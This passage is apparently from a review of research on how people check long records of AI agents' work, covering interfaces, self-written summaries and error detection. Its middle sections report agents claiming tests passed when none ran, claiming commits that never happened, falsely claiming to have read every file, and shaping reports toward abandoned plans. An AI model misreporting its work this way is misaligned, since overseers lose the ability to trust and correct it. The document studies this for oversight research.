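| Confidence when missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors faster with the new interface (g = −0.65, where g is the difference measured in standard deviations, corrected for small samples), but the interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12 and so includes no effect. Over all answers, the time saved was smaller (g = −0.29). Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18), entirely because participants raised two fewer false alarms; they caught no additional errors.

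People who missed an error were more confident with the new interface (g = 0.85). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that its row of green ticks was the cause. They had prepared the checklists by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the agent's record described it as met, so the ticks repeated the agent's mistakes. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

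### Labels written by the system under review

A judge can choose well which closed items to open only if their labels are informative. In an agent's record, the agent usually writes these labels as summaries of its own steps. If it makes a mistake without noticing, it will describe the faulty step as a success, and the judge can't tell from the label that this step most needs opening.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much such summaries contain by comparing coding agents' closing reports with the software's logs of their actions. They used 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with agents on their own projects. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the log from the report alone, it scored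 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

These figures show how little a reviewer has to go on when choosing what to open. They don't show that the reports are bad, since a summary has to leave things out. The share of actions that reports omitted was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a report that omits a lot is not a warning sign.

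Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards the agent's original plan. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Their repair index is the share of the report that fits the plan minus the share that fits the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but reads and edits the file without running the tests. If its report mentions all three actions, the whole report fits the plan and two-thirds fits the log, so the index is one-third.

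Across 2,327 sessions, the index had a median of zero, so reports did not generally match the plan better than the log. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55), and where they departed most, the typical report was closer to the abandoned plan than to the log. Controlling for the length of the three sequences barely changed this. Part of the relation may still come from how the index is defined, since a log that matches the plan badly will often match a report about the same task badly too.

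One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files and never run them. Another reported sending its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained no command that did so. A person checked 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle and found a supporting action for only 36. The share among all claims is probably higher, because these were the hard cases. A language model judged 66 of the same 99 claims to be supported. Because the model and the person agreed so poorly, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from the model's estimate of how many claims were unsupported overall.

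In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) directly tested one common label, the claim to have read everything. They gave agents based on 12 models a set of files to review, such as the code of a billing service, and used the log to see which files each agent had opened. The standard was lenient: one distinctive line was enough for a file to count. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap.

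Agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs and opened every file in 366. Even if agents claimed a complete review in all 366 of those runs, only 47% of such claims would be true. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Software could write part of the label instead, taking the number of files opened or tests run from the log rather than from the agent's account. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any reported outcome, such as passing tests, if the log contains no action that would have verified it. A judge could open the marked items first. This catches tests that never ran, but not tests that checked the wrong thing.

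### Where in the record errors begin

If labels are poor guides, a step's position might help. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and mark where the error that caused each failure began. In the 88 runs that also had human labels, the median starting point was 18% of the way through. The model often placed the start earlier than the step human annotators had called decisive, usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption.

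If this held for a 50-step record with one error, the error would be in the first nine steps half the time. A reviewer who opened five of those nine at random would find it 28% of the time, compared with 10% for five steps chosen at random from the whole record. The real benefit is uncertain, because most of these runs were much shorter than 50 steps, no person checked the full set of the model's annotations, and a reviewer doesn't know in advance that a run has failed.

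In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only seven runs. In one failed run, an agent assigned to verify results noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A reviewer who opened that step could have caught the mistake, but the step's label gave no reason to open it.

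### Reading faster and understanding more

Two newer interfaces make long records easier to use, but neither evaluation measured whether reviewers caught more errors. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent's work at several levels of detail, including a timeline, a feed of actions and the raw commands. Eight people answered questions about two finished runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and what files it had produced. With AgentGUI, they took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with a standard dashboard.

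The quiz measures comprehension and the ability to look things up. It also gave the location of the relevant information, so participants didn't have to choose what to open, which is the choice that matters most for partial inspection.

Atlas, the interface by Suh and colleagues, draws a run as a tree with the research goal at the top and one item for each turn the agent took. Its branches show the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with a recorded reason for those it ruled out. The branches are alternatives, unlike the subquestions in the museum tree, which all have to be right. Atlas initially groups the ruled-out directions into one tile that the reader can enlarge.

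Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs of about 84 minutes on their own research questions, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer, with the same time for each. They rated how well they understood the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 without it, although the chat contained the same information about abandoned directions. Their median workload rating was 8.8 out of 20 with Atlas and 12.0 without it. These are the participants' own ratings, and Suh and colleagues state that the study does not establish that Atlas makes checking more accurate.

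During a week of free use, one participant concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. In the earlier interviews, one researcher found by accident that an agent's experiment used 20 samples instead of 2,000, and another traced an invalid experiment to a single faulty line of code. But a tree of decisions could easily leave errors like these at the bottom, under a reasonable label.

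### Checking a coding agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did measure errors caught. They had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

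They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Dissanayake and colleagues used the logs to see how far each attempt at checking got:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
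| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect in other ways. In one task, the code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge.

Participants chose the right check, the equivalent of opening the right item in the earlier arithmetic, in 49% of tasks. When they did, they recognised the defect 86% of the time. They missed far more defects by choosing the wrong check than by misreading the right one. This happened even without a tight inspection budget, since the code was short enough to read in full.

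Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents had no clear effect. After three tasks, participants learned how they had done, and the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks as often as before, but those checks more often led them to recognise the defect. Practice probably explains part of the improvement. Success also varied by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on the refunds task.

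Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had caught a defect, but they did have some sense of how carefully they had looked. Sixteen participants caught one hidden defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points out of 5 more thorough on the task where they succeeded. They also spent longer on the defects they fixed, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those they did not fix.

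A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. When a hidden defect came straight after a task in which the agent had obviously failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came between them, they fixed it in only one of 11. Only six people were in the second situation, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern holds, a reviewer reading a long record would become less careful with every sound step, and most steps in a good agent's record are sound.
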